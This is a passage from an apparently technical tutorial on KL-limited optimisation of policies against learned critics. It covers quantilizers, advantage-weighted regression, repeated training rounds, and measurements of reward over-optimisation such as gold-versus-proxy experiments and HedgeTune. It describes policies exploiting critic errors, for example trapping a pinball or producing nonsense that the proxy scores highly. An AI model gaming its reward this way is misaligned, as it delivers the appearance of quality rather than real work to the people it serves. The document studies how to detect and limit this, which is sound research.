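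*Embedded Agency* also warns that lowering q will seem to improve performance while the risk grows, until the system fails, perhaps suddenly. The formula k/q doesn't prevent this, because it limits the average cost but doesn't indicate when the cost will appear.

#### Quantilizers in practice

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed scores. In one, a car had to escape a valley but earned points for being far to the right. In another, a one-legged robot had to hop forward but earned points for leaning. The third was a pinball game where a player could score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey counted as a fault. The quantilizers learned by imitating only the best-scoring of several hundred to several thousand human demonstrations.

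The quantilizers did better than reinforcement learning on all three tasks, as measured by the true objective. Compared with plain imitation of all the demonstrations, choosing from the top 1% clearly helped in the hopping task, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two. Pinball was the only task in which the theory gave a guarantee, because the hidden part of its score could only be a penalty.

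These experiments don't refute the theorem, which applies to exact sampling from the reference policy and doesn't guarantee an improvement over it. Carey's quantilizers were networks trained on a limited number of demonstrations, so they only approximated the filtered distribution, and approximation errors can push the ratio above its limit. Similarly, best-of-n sampling guarantees a ratio of at most n when n samples are drawn for each answer, but training a model to imitate the winners doesn't.

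### Support

The support of a policy is the set of outputs it gives nonzero probability. Tilting, best-of-n and filtering can't produce an output outside the reference policy's support. Tilting multiplies the output's zero probability by a finite number, which leaves it at zero, and best-of-n and filtering only choose among outputs the reference policy has already produced.

Taylor's guarantee depends on this restriction. If a policy gives any probability to an output that the reference policy never produces, that output could cause unlimited loss without affecting k. Carey points out that some common ways of combining imitation with optimisation have this flaw. One example is choosing the single action with the best weighted sum of score and resemblance to the demonstrations. When actions vary continuously, the reference policy gives any single action zero probability, so the possible loss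 is unlimited, however closely the action resembles the demonstrations.

For a robot with a fixed list of permitted actions, the support can be a safeguard, because an action missing from the list stays impossible. A language model's support rules out almost nothing. The model computes token probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates a number for each token in the vocabulary and rescales the results to add up to 1. Every exponential is positive, so every token has some probability in every position. The support therefore contains every text up to the length limit, including dangerous instructions and random strings of characters. A model trained to predict what people do will also give some probability to actions those people would never take.

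Some systems exclude improbable tokens during sampling, for instance by drawing only from the 50 most likely tokens at each step. This shrinks the support, so best-of-n on such samples can't return a text that needs an excluded token. But the cut-off removes particular wordings, and a harmful answer can usually be written with likely tokens. It also doesn't restrict a model that engineers later train with a KL penalty, unless they apply the same cut-off to that model.

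## Training on weighted data, repeated rounds and long sequences

Best-of-16 needs 16 draws for every answer, but a network trained to imitate the winners needs only one. A network can learn to imitate a tilt in the same way, by training on recorded outputs that are each weighted by exp(v/β). The formulas so far describe the target policy that the network is trained to imitate. The trained network can end up closer to the reference policy than the target is, or much further away. Repeating the training, or applying it to every step of a long task, can also move the policy well beyond a budget set for one step.

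### Advantage-weighted regression

Advantage-weighted regression alternates between collecting data and two ordinary supervised fits. Peng and colleagues ran each round on standard simulated control tasks as follows.

1. The current policy acts for about 2,000 steps. The records go into a buffer that holds the latest 50,000.
2. A critic network learns to predict the return from each state in the buffer, by minimising its squared error over 200 gradient steps.
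3. Each recorded action gets the weight exp((R − V)/β). R is an estimate of the return that followed the action, V is the critic's prediction for the state, and β is 0.05.
4. Any weight above 20 becomes 20, because very large weights can make the gradients explode.
5. The policy network takes 1,000 gradient steps to raise the weighted log probability of the recorded actions.

Apart from the cap in step 4, this procedure projects the tilted policy onto the policies that the network can represent. In a given state, let π* be the tilted policy and π_θ the network's policy. Then

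KL(π* ‖ π_θ) = Σ_a π*(a) ln π*(a) − Σ_a π*(a) ln π_θ(a)

Training can't change the first sum. In the second, we can replace π*(a) with π_ref(a)·exp(A/β)/Z, where π_ref is the policy, or mixture of policies, that produced the data. The second sum becomes

(1/Z) · E_{π_ref}[ exp(A/β) · ln π_θ(a) ]

This is an average over recorded actions, so raising their weighted log probability brings the network closer to the tilted policy without requiring samples from that policy.

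The loss in the paper omits the factor 1/Z, which varies between states. A network that can match the tilted policy in every state would still do so, but a more limited network fits states with a large Z more closely at the expense of the others. This may be why subtracting V matters in practice, although it doesn't change the exact tilt. Without V, states in which every action leads to a high return would dominate the fit. Peng and colleagues found that removing V noticeably hurt performance, as did training only on the latest policy's data. On a simulated four-legged robot, their full method reached an average return of 5,067, compared with 181 for the older reward-weighted regression, which neither subtracts V nor uses data from earlier policies.

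### Why the divergence has to be measured

For a given critic and reference policy, the temperature determines the KL divergence of the tilted policy. It doesn't determine the divergence of the trained network, for three reasons.

Because the data are finite, a few records dominate the fit when weights are very unequal. A common measure of this is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which is roughly the number of equally weighted records that would give equally precise averages. For Gaussian scores, the effective sample size as a fraction of the data is exp(−σ²/β²), which equals exp(−2·KL).

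| KL of the tilted policy (nats) | Effective share | Effective records out of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37% | 18,400 |
| 1 | 13.5% | 6,800 |
| 2 | 1.8% | 916 |
| 4 | 0.03% | 17 |

For any weights, the effective share is 1/(1 + χ²), where χ² is the target's chi-squared divergence from the reference policy. The tilt therefore uses data less efficiently than the other methods. At a KL divergence of 2 nats, the effective share is 13.5% for a threshold filter and about 10% for weights that imitate best-of-19. With few effective records, a network can memorise individual actions instead of learning the target distribution. Peng and colleagues saw unstable training with small buffers and suggested that overfitting might be the cause.

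Clipping the weights also changes the target. In the earlier maths question, which the model answers correctly 1% of the time, right answers have an advantage of 0.99 and wrong ones −0.01. At β = 0.05, the exact tilt would almost always be right, with a divergence of 4.6 nats. With the weights capped at 20, the target is right only 20% of the time, with a divergence of 0.42 nats. The cap also makes the choice of baseline matter, since using the raw scores of 1 and 0 instead of advantages lowers the capped target's success rate to 17%.

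The third reason is that a network assigns probabilities to actions that nobody recorded. Suppose driving records show cars passing an obstacle on the left and on the right equally often, with steering values clustered around −1 and +1 and a standard deviation of 0.1 in each cluster. If the critic rates both routes equally, all the weights are equal and the tilted policy is the same as the data. But many control policies are Gaussian, with a single peak. The Gaussian that best fits these records has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1, so it often steers straight at the obstacle. Its divergence from the data is about 18 nats, while the tilted policy's is zero.

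The remedy is to sample from the trained policy and average the log ratios, as engineers already do for language models. This is harder in robotics. A buffer that mixes human demonstrations with the actions of old policies has no model of its probabilities, so someone would have to train one. Newer robot policies can represent several peaks, but engineers often can't compute their probabilities exactly.

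### Safeguards in recent methods

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ALOE*, use advantage weights to train a large model that controls robots from camera images and written instructions. Their buffer contains demonstrations, human corrections and the actions of earlier policies. Several critics score each short sequence of actions, and the method uses the lowest of their scores, so an action on which the critics disagree gets less credit. The weight is then

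exp( clip(A/β, −ε, ε) )

which limits small weights as well as large ones. Since the clipped exponent has a range of 2ε, the earlier cap for bounded scores limits the target's divergence from the data to ε²/2 nats. With ε = 1, for example, the target stays within half a nat of the data for any critic and any β. An upper cap alone gives no such guarantee, because the other weights can still be close to zero.

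The researchers tested the method on packing phones, folding laundry, sorting products and assembling phones, with 60 trials per task. It had the highest success rate on all four. One method it beat, advantage-weighted regression, used the same policy update but a critic that predicts average returns under the buffer's mixture of policies. That comparison is therefore stronger evidence for the new critic than for the clipping.

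*CAWR* (Hu, 2025) addresses poor actions in recorded data, which Hu calls corruption. For a Gaussian policy with fixed variance, advantage-weighted regression minimises a weighted squared error, so the best fit is the weighted average of the recorded actions. In the driving example, suppose passing on the left is better and its records have e times the weight of the others. The average is then −0.46, which still steers the car towards the obstacle. Minimising the absolute error instead gives the weighted median, near −1. Hu proposes this loss and three others that reduce the influence of distant actions.

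He also draws records with high advantages more often during training. In the exponential version, the same function of the advantage sets both how often a record is drawn and its weight in the loss. The two multiply, so resampling is equivalent to halving the temperature. With Gaussian advantages and no clipping, this quadruples the target's KL divergence. Resampling also weakens the cap, because the cap applies only to the weights in the loss.

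Most of the improvement in Hu's tests seems to come from this stronger selection. One dataset for a simulated running robot mixes records from a mediocre policy and an expert one. Training on it with the squared error alone scored 63, and with the absolute error alone 59, where 100 is near expert level. With resampling, both scored about 93. On a dataset from a mediocre hopping policy, the absolute error scored 61 alone and 86 with resampling. These are the best scores at any point in training, so they don't show any later decline.

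A third approach, used by Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Stochastic MeanFlow Policies*, replaces the exponential weight with the action's advantage, or with zero if the advantage is negative. They argue that exponential weights can concentrate training on a few samples and magnify the critic's errors. The next table compares the targets for Gaussian scores with standard deviation σ, assuming the network fits each target exactly.

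| Weights | KL (nats) | Gain in average score | Effective share of data | Largest probability ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, β = σ/2 | 2.00 | 2.00σ | 1.8% | No limit |
| The same, capped at 20 | 0.90 | 1.26σ | 29% | 5.5 |
| Advantage if positive, otherwise zero | 0.98 | 1.25σ | 32% | No limit |
| Equal weights for the top 13.5% | 2.00 | 1.61σ | 13.5% | 7.4 |

The capped and linear weights give almost the same gain and use far more of the data, but they produce slightly more divergence than the 0.79 nats an exact tilt would need. The linear weights also produce the same divergence regardless of the critic's scale, since doubling the scores doubles every weight.

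In the full method, the weighted fit is only one of three terms in the loss. Another term pushes the policy directly towards actions with higher critic scores, and the figure of 0.98 nats doesn't limit that term's effect. The method had the highest average return on six of seven simulated control tasks, and removing the weighted fit lowered performance on all of them. This supports including the weighted fit but doesn't show that linear weights are better than exponential ones.

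### Repeated rounds

Training usually runs for many rounds, and each round often takes the latest policy as its reference. If the critic stays the same, the tilts add up. After k exact rounds at temperature β, the policy is

π_k(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(k·v(y)/β)

which is a single tilt at temperature β/k. With Gaussian scores, KL divergence is proportional to the square of the total tilt. Ten rounds of 0.1 nats each therefore end 10 nats from the start, rather than 1.

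Repeated rounds of best-of-n also compound. In best-of-4, the winner's quantile under the original policy is below u with probability u⁴. If a network learns to imitate the winners exactly, the best of four outputs from the new policy is below u with probability u¹⁶. After five rounds the exponent is 1,024, so the policy is the same as best-of-1,024 from the original policy.

| Procedure | Sum of the rounds' KL (nats) | KL from the original policy (nats) |
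|---|---|---|
| Ten tilts, Gaussian scores | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| Five rounds of best-of-4 | 3.2 | 5.9 |
| Five rounds of keeping the top half | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The log of the final probability ratio is the sum of the log ratios from the separate rounds. The final KL divergence averages this sum over the final policy's outputs, whereas each round's KL divergence averages that round's log ratio over that round's outputs. The log ratio from the first of the ten tilts averages 0.1 over the outputs of the policy that tilt produces, but 1.9 over the outputs of the tenth policy, because those outputs score much higher. With filters, the two averages are equal, because every output that survives a round has the same log ratio for that round.

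So training removes the practical limit that compute places on best-of-n. Five rounds of best-of-4 take 20 samples per prompt, while best-of-1,024 takes 1,024 samples for every answer.

If the critic changes between rounds, the exponent is the sum of all the critics' scores divided by β, so how far the policy moves depends on how much the critics agree. For Gaussian scores, ten critics that agree completely move the policy by the 10 nats in the table, but ten with independent scores move it by only 1 nat. Preferences that the critics share accumulate fastest, whether they reflect true quality or a common error.

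### Fixed and moving references

A penalty that refers only to the latest policy limits how fast the policy changes, but not how far it eventually goes. A penalty that refers to the original policy limits the total. He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Advantage Regression*, combine the two for language models:

maximise E_π[A] − α·KL(π ‖ π_ref) − β·KL(π ‖ π_t)

Here π_ref is the original policy and π_t is the latest one. The solution is

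π_{t+1} ∝ π_ref^(α/(α+β)) · π_t^(β/(α+β)) · exp(A/(α+β))

so the temperature within a round is α + β. To see where repeated rounds lead, suppose that the critic is fixed and that the latest policy is a tilt of the original by exp(c_t·v). Substituting this into the solution gives

c_{t+1} = (β·c_t + 1) / (α + β)

If c starts at 0, it approaches 1/α. With exact updates, the policy therefore converges to the ordinary tilt at temperature α, and β affects only how fast it converges. The next table shows the divergence from the original policy for Gaussian scores with unit variance. Both columns use a temperature of 5 within each round.

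| Rounds | Moving reference only (α = 0, β = 5) | Both references (α = 0.5, β = 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 nats | 0.02 nats |
| 10 | 2.0 | 0.85 |
| 30 | 18 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 200 | 2.0 |

Conventional RLHF also uses a moving reference alongside its KL penalty, because PPO's update rule keeps each new policy close to the previous one.

In tests of He and colleagues' method on conversations, the best setting was α + β = 0.05, with α making up a tenth of the total. The algorithm first rescales advantages to unit variance. If scores are Gaussian, an exact tilt would then be 200 nats from the original policy after the first round alone, but the algorithm caps the weights at 20. An answer reaches the cap when it is 0.15 standard deviations above average, and answers below average get almost no weight. The update is close to a filter that keeps the better 44% of answers, and its target is 0.73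 nats from the original policy. This may help explain why totals of 0.01 and 0.03 worked nearly as well as 0.05.

The cap also weakens the effect of the fixed reference. The method multiplies each answer's weight by (π_ref/π_t)^(α/(α+β)), so answers that have already become much more likely should count for less. But the cap applies to the product, and the uncapped weight of an answer one standard deviation above average is so large that the discount has no effect until the answer's log ratio reaches about 170. If α is 80% of α + β, the discount takes effect at about 21. He et al. found that larger shares for α led to shorter answers and lower win rates, as expected from a stronger tie to the original model.

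They also compared their method with repeated imitation of best-of-n winners, training a 7-billion-parameter model on scores from a larger one. GPT-4 Turbo preferred each method's summaries of Reddit posts to the original model's about 98% of the time. The summaries averaged 250 characters with the two penalties and 409 with best-of-n. The researchers credit the penalties with keeping answers short, but the methods also weight answers differently, so this comparison alone doesn't isolate the penalties' effect.

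In advantage-weighted regression, the buffer is a slowly moving reference. With 2,000 new records per round, a buffer of 50,000 keeps each record for 25 rounds, so the reference is a mixture of the last 25 policies. Peng and colleagues tried sizes from 5,000 to 500,000 and found that larger buffers made training steadier but could slow it down. Even the largest buffer eventually discards the original policy's actions. If the data never change, as with a fixed set of demonstrations, the reference stays fixed too.

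### Long sequences

A policy that makes many choices in a row accumulates divergence over them. If h_t is everything that has happened before step t, the divergence of the whole sequence is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_t E_{h_t∼π}[ KL( π(·|h_t) ‖ π_ref(·|h_t) ) ]

because the probability of a sequence is a product and its logarithm is a sum. Selecting the best of four candidates costs up to 0.64 nats each time. For a 100-token answer, the total depends on how often the selection takes place.

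| Best-of-4 selection | Number of selections | KL limit (nats) | Largest probability ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | 1 | 0.64 | 4 |
| Every 20 tokens | 5 | 3.2 | 1,024 |
| Every token | 100 | 64 | 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ |

All three versions generate 400 tokens per answer, so the divergence increases without extra sampling. The five selections within one answer produce less divergence than five rounds of training on whole answers, which produced 5.9 nats. Each selection in the blockwise version acts on a different part of the text, so the other selections don't increase its average log ratio.

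Blockwise selection can use a KL budget efficiently. Suppose the score is a sum of independent Gaussian contributions from the five blocks, and let σ be the standard deviation of the whole answer's score. Selecting the best of four at each block then raises the total by 2.30σ. Best-of-64 on whole answers raises it by 2.34σ at almost the same divergence, but generates 16 times as many tokens. However, blockwise selection requires the critic to score unfinished text, and the early part of an answer may be a poor guide to the quality of the whole.

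Even with a small limit on each step, the total divergence can therefore be large. In a robot task of 1,000 steps, an average of 0.01 nats per step adds up to 10 nats. The cap that Peng and colleagues start from also averages over the states that the old policies visited, whereas the sequence formula averages over those that the new policy visits. Suppose the new policy differs by 5 nats in a state that the old policies reached 1% of the time. That state adds 0.05 nats to the capped average, but if the new policy reaches it half the time, it adds 2.5 nats to the true divergence.

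#### The soft value

Tilting a whole sequence by its score gives a different result from tilting each step by the average score that follows. Suppose a model is equally likely to begin an answer with a safe approach or an ambitious one. The safe approach always scores 0.5. The ambitious one scores 1 in 40% of cases and 0 otherwise, averaging 0.4. At β = 0.2, tilting by the average scores would make the model choose the safe approach 62% of the time.

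The exact tilt over whole answers chooses the ambitious approach 83% of the time. It also tilts the later choices, which raises the ambitious approach's success rate from 40% to 99%, so the first choice has to take this into account. The quantity that does so is the soft value of a partial sequence h:

V_soft(h) = β ln E_{π_ref}[ exp(v(y)/β) | h ]

The average runs over the reference policy's completions of h. In the example, the soft value is 0.5 for the safe approach and 0.82 for the ambitious one. The exact tilt chooses each next step a with probability

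π_β(a|h) = π_ref(a|h) · exp( [V_soft(h,a) − V_soft(h)] / β )

and multiplying these probabilities along a sequence gives the tilted policy for the whole. In the example, it scores 0.91 on average and diverges from the reference policy by 0.95 nats. Tilting each step by average scores gives 0.68 and 0.35 nats. After subtracting the KL penalty, the exact tilt is ahead by 0.72 to 0.61.

Advantage-weighted regression uses average returns rather than soft values, so applying it at every step doesn't produce the tilt over whole sequences. The soft value before the first token is β ln Z, where Z is the unknown normaliser discussed earlier. Computing soft values at every step therefore means finding a normaliser for each partial answer.

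## How true quality changes as the KL budget is spent

When engineers optimise a policy against a learned critic, true quality usually rises at first and then falls, while the critic's score keeps rising. The fall in true quality is called over-optimisation. Where it begins depends on the critic's errors, which the KL formulas don't describe, so choosing a limit in nats requires independent evidence of true quality.

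### The gold-model experiment

Measuring quality across a range of KL values takes many human judgments, which are expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost by replacing the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, whose score counted as true quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and optimized policies against the proxies' scores. The main policy was a 1.2-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, fine-tuned on examples of people following instructions.

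One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-n gave these answers:

| n | Winning answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confused text about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | "A sponge" | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A description of a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

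Ten samples were enough to find the right answer, but with 100 the proxy scored nonsense highest. Results for single prompts are erratic, as the last row shows, but averages over many prompts follow smooth curves. The gold model also has errors, since it scored the pothole above the sponge in the last row, and the experiment can't detect the harm from optimising towards those errors.

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. They set the initial policy's average score to zero and fitted two formulas:

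best-of-n: gold score = d·(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d·(a − b·ln d)

The coefficients a and b are positive and depend on the method and the critic. For Gaussian scores, a tilt raises the critic's score in proportion to d, so we would expect a gain like a·d if the critic's errors never got worse. The term with b is the loss from over-optimisation.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the curve they had already fitted predicted the new results well. This is much better evidence than a good fit to existing data. The formula for reinforcement learning has weaker support. They picked it from several candidates because it fitted and extrapolated best, and they note that it can't be right near the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

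### Where the curves peak

The best-of-n curve has slope a − 2b·d, which is zero at

d = a/(2b), so KL = a²/(4b²), with a gold score of a²/(4b)

For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b·ln d − b, which is zero at

d = e^(a/b − 1), so KL = e^(2a/b − 2), with a gold score of b·e^(a/b − 1)

Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.25 for best-of-n. True quality then peaks at 4 nats, or about 147 samples, with a gain of 1 point. The peak for reinforcement learning is harder to predict because a/b appears in an exponent. If a/b is 2.5, overestimating it by 10% raises the predicted KL at the peak by 65%, while the same error raises it by 21% for best-of-n.

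Dividing each formula by its maximum gives a curve that no longer depends on a and b:

| KL as a multiple of the peak's KL | Gain from best-of-n, as a share of the maximum | Gain from reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 95% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 83% | 92% |
| 4 | 0% | 61% |
| 7.4 | −195% | 0% |

For best-of-n, stopping at half the KL at which true quality peaks gives up only 9% of the possible gain, while going to four times that KL loses all of it. Stopping early also saves computing. In the example with a peak at 147 samples, half the KL is 2 nats, which takes 19 samples.

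#### What moves the peak

Suppose the critic's score is true quality plus independent noise, and both are Gaussian. An answer's expected true quality is then a fixed fraction of its score, measured from the average:

Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(noise)]

If the two variances are equal, half of any gain in score is real, however strong the selection. Gao and colleagues point out that noise of this kind lowers the slope of the gold curve but can't make it turn down. They attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the critic's training data. A critic might learn that longer answers are better, for example, because this was true in its data, and go on rewarding length well beyond the point where it helps. (Independent noise with heavy enough tails can also cancel the gain, which the next section takes up.)

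Larger proxies did better. Both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, the same value of a fit all sizes, while b fell as size increased. More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons, below which proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons made a large difference to the gold score, but training for four passes over the same comparisons had no effect.

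Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The comparison covers only two sizes. If it holds more widely, a KL limit measured for one policy could be a reasonable first guess for a larger policy with the same critic, but not for the same policy with a new critic.

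### Why a limit doesn't transfer between methods

Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same stage in both the rise and the later fall of true quality. In best-of-n, KL grows with the logarithm of n. In PPO without a KL penalty, Gao and colleagues found that it grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Repeatedly tilting a distribution of Gaussian scores also makes KL grow with the square of the number of tilts.

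The earlier identity implies that a policy that needs much more KL than the tilt with the same average critic score must be far from that tilt, as PPO's policies evidently were. Part of their divergence came from changes that the critic didn't reward. Gao and colleagues give this as a reason not to use KL to compare how much different methods have optimised. They add that, conversely, a small but well-aimed change could alter behaviour substantially with little KL.

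The two methods look more alike in a plot of gold score against proxy score. Reinforcement learning at first needed a higher proxy score to reach the same gold score, but its best gold score was higher than best-of-n's. An engineer who applied the best KL for best-of-n to PPO would stop much too early and miss that higher gold score.

#### The KL penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. When they added one, the policy reached a higher proxy score at any given KL, but the gold score didn't measurably improve. The gold score depended only on the KL reached, so a stronger penalty had the same effect on it as stopping the unpenalised run earlier.

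This matters for anyone who hopes a penalty will steer the policy towards better answers, not just keep it close to its starting point. In this experiment, the extra score per nat came entirely from the critic's errors. However, the researchers warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they mostly used PPO's default settings. PPO's own limit on each update also still applied, so even the runs "without a penalty" were regularised. The researchers don't know why that indirect limit led to less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty.

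#### Refreshing the critic

Many developers collect new comparisons during training and retrain the critic on the current policy's answers. Gao and colleagues work out what their formula implies for this. Suppose training covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a new critic for each stage, and a and b stay the same. Each stage contributes (d/k)·(a − b·ln(d/k)), so the total is

d·(a − b·ln d + b·ln k)

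The gain from refreshing is b·d·ln k. With this gain included, the total peaks at k times the original distance d, and therefore at k² times the original KL, and the highest gold score is k times as large. With two critics in succession, the policy could usefully move four times as far in KL.

The calculation is valid only if d, rather than KL, adds up across stages, as it does for successive tilts by the same Gaussian scores. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail when stages become very short, but they didn't test this. Under the formula, any loss that lowers a, such as the effect of independent noise, also remains unchanged.

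### Later evidence for the rise and fall

Khalaf and colleagues repeated the gold-and-proxy design on a smaller scale. Their policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. Their proxies had 44 million parameters and were trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, with deliberate noise in a quarter of the labels in some runs. The researchers scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Some proxies produced the familiar rise and fall in true quality. Other proxies' scores conflicted with the gold model's from the start, so any selection made the answers worse than the reference policy's.

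*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) provides a more independent test because it measures true quality by whether a maths answer is correct, not by a second reward model. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, a weak critic first raised accuracy and then lowered it as n grew. With the small language model Phi-3-Mini and 8,192 samples, about 8 nats by the usual formula, accuracy ended 5.6% below the base model's. Three stronger critics still raised it by 4% to 13% at 8,192 samples. Whether spending 8 nats raises or lowers accuracy can therefore depend on the critic, even with the same questions and policy.

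### When there is only one turning point

If true quality could rise and fall repeatedly as n grows, finding the best n would mean searching the whole range. Khalaf and colleagues offer a theorem to rule this out. They assume that no two answers have the same critic score and that true quality is bounded, and they convert scores to quantiles. According to the theorem, the average true quality of best-of-n then either moves in one direction or has exactly one turning point. The theorem also covers best-of-Poisson and exponential tilts.

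The theorem is false as stated. Suppose that answers at critic quantile u have an average true quality of

13u − 23u² + 12u³

which is positive and bounded, as the theorem requires. Since uᵏ averages n/(n+k) under best-of-n, the average quality is easy to compute. It is 1.83 for a single sample, rises to 1.97 at n = 2, falls to 1.88 at n = 9, and rises again to 1.97 at n = 100. A critic could produce this pattern if it overrated long-winded answers but still ranked the best answers above them. The error in the proof is that it applies a theorem about sign changes to a function that itself changes with n.

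A slightly weaker result does hold, and it has a short proof. Let q(u) be the average true quality at quantile u, and suppose that q only rises and then falls, with its peak at u₀. Integrating by parts gives the average quality under best-of-n as

f(n) = q(1) − ∫₀¹ q′(u)·uⁿ du

and so its slope in n is

f′(n) = ∫₀¹ q′(u)·uⁿ·(−ln u) du

The factor uⁿ·(−ln u) is positive, so quantiles below u₀ contribute positively to the slope and those above it negatively. Dividing the integral by u₀ⁿ doesn't change its sign. As n grows, (u/u₀)ⁿ shrinks for every u below u₀ and grows for every u above it, so the positive part of the divided integral shrinks and the negative part grows. The slope can therefore change sign at most once, from positive to negative. The same holds for tilts as the temperature falls. KL rises as n rises or the temperature falls, so true quality plotted against KL also has at most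 one peak.

So whether true quality has a single peak as the KL budget is spent depends on how it varies along the critic's ranking, which one can check on labelled answers. The same condition applies to averages over prompts if answers are ranked within each prompt, because best-of-n gives the same distribution of quantiles on every prompt.

Khalaf and colleagues illustrate the usual case with true quality proportional to u¹²·(1 − u), scaled to a maximum of 1. It rises up to about the 92nd percentile and then drops to zero at the top. The average under best-of-n is proportional to n/[(n+12)(n+13)]:

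| n | KL (nats) | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 1.57 | 0.68 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.37 |
| 156 | 4.06 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.03 |

The critic in this example ranks answers correctly over more than nine-tenths of its range. True quality is highest at best-of-12 and best-of-13, which tie, and best-of-156 is no better than a random answer.

### HedgeTune

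Khalaf and colleagues also developed HedgeTune, an algorithm that finds the turning point from a sample of answers that have both critic scores and true scores. It works as follows for best-of-n.

1. Draw answers from the reference policy and score each with the critic and with the trusted measure of quality.
2. Replace each critic score with its quantile.
3. Find the n at which the estimated slope is zero, that is, at which the average of q(u)·(1 + n·ln u)·u^(n−1) over the sample is zero. Bisection or Newton's method will do.
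4. Round to a whole number.

In the example above, the solution is the square root of 156, or about 12.5. The method doesn't need the language model's probabilities, and one calibration can be reused as long as nothing changes. Obtaining the trusted scores takes the most resources. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them from a language model judge or a reward model that is too slow for everyday use. The calibration then protects only against errors that the judge or reward model doesn't share.

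The first test of the method used 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post and a deliberately corrupted critic. The critic's scores matched true quality except among the best summaries, which it ranked in reverse. HedgeTune found where true quality peaked for best-of-n and best-of-Poisson. When the reversal affected only the top 5%, soft best-of-n with a tuned temperature beat ordinary best-of-n by about 10% from roughly 50 samples upwards. Reward here was the chance that the chosen summary was at least 10% better than a random one. In the runs with trained proxies, a well-chosen temperature also kept true quality near its peak as n grew.

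However, the guarantee does not cover soft best-of-n, and Khalaf and colleagues report that the standard estimates became numerically unstable for it. Where quality has two turning points, a root-finder can also return the wrong one. In the earlier counterexample, it might return n = 9, a local minimum.

Computing the whole curve avoids this and needs no extra data. Suppose M answers to a prompt have both kinds of score, and sort them by the critic. If one picks n of the M at random, the answer in position i from the bottom is the winner with probability

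C(i−1, n−1) / C(M, n)

where C(M, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from M. Weighting the true scores by these probabilities gives an unbiased estimate of the quality of best-of-n, for every n up to M at once. Gao and colleagues used an estimator of this kind for their curves.

### Coverage and the cost of critic errors

The turning point exists because the critic's errors matter more as selection gets stronger. Huang and colleagues make this quantitative with two numbers. The first is the critic's error on the reference policy's own answers:

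ε² = E_{π_ref}[ (v − true quality)² ]

The second is the coverage coefficient of a policy π, which is its average probability ratio:

C(π) = E_π[ π(y)/π_ref(y) ]

The coverage coefficient equals 1 plus the chi-squared divergence. On the maths question that the reference policy gets right 1% of the time, a policy that is always right has a probability ratio of 100 to the reference on every answer it gives, so its coverage coefficient is 100. A low coefficient means the reference policy already produces the desired answers fairly often.

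By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the critic's average error under any policy π is at most

ε·√C(π)

The inequality ties KL to critic error only loosely, since C can be enormous when KL is small. For best-of-n, C is at most n²/(2n−1), or roughly n/2, so the possible error grows with the square root of n. With true quality and scores between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, the numbers are:

| n | KL (nats) | Largest possible average error |
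|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.15 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.29 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.57 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 1 (no protection) |

Such errors are possible even in a critic that is nearly always right. Suppose the critic scores one answer in 16 too high by 0.4, enough to rank it above every correctly scored answer, and scores the rest exactly. Then ε is 0.1. Best-of-16 returns an overrated answer 64% of the time, and the average error of the answers it returns is 0.26, close to the limit of 0.29. Or suppose 1% of answers are worthless but get a perfect score of 1, which no other answer gets. Again ε is 0.1, and best-of-n returns a worthless answer 15% of the time at n = 16, 47% at n = 64 and practically always at n = 1,000.

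#### How many samples to draw

Huang and colleagues measure a method by its regret, the amount by which its average true quality falls short of some better policy π\*. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and with quality between 0 and 1, they prove that the regret of best-of-n is at most about

C(π\*)/n + ε·√n

The first term falls with n because more samples are more likely to include an answer as good as π\* would give. The second is the growing cost of critic errors. The two are equal when

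n = (C(π\*)/ε)^(2/3)

With a coverage coefficient of 10 and ε = 0.01, the formula suggests an n of about 100. A critic with ten times the error would lower the best n by a factor of 4.6. The formula leaves out constants, and nobody knows C(π\*) for a real task, so it is more useful for predicting the direction of a change than for choosing n. It does explain why a better critic allows more selection.

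At the best n, regret shrinks in proportion to ε^(2/3) as the critic improves. Huang and colleagues show that best-of-n can't do better than this in general. They also show that no method of any kind can guarantee a regret below

¼·ε·√C(π\*)

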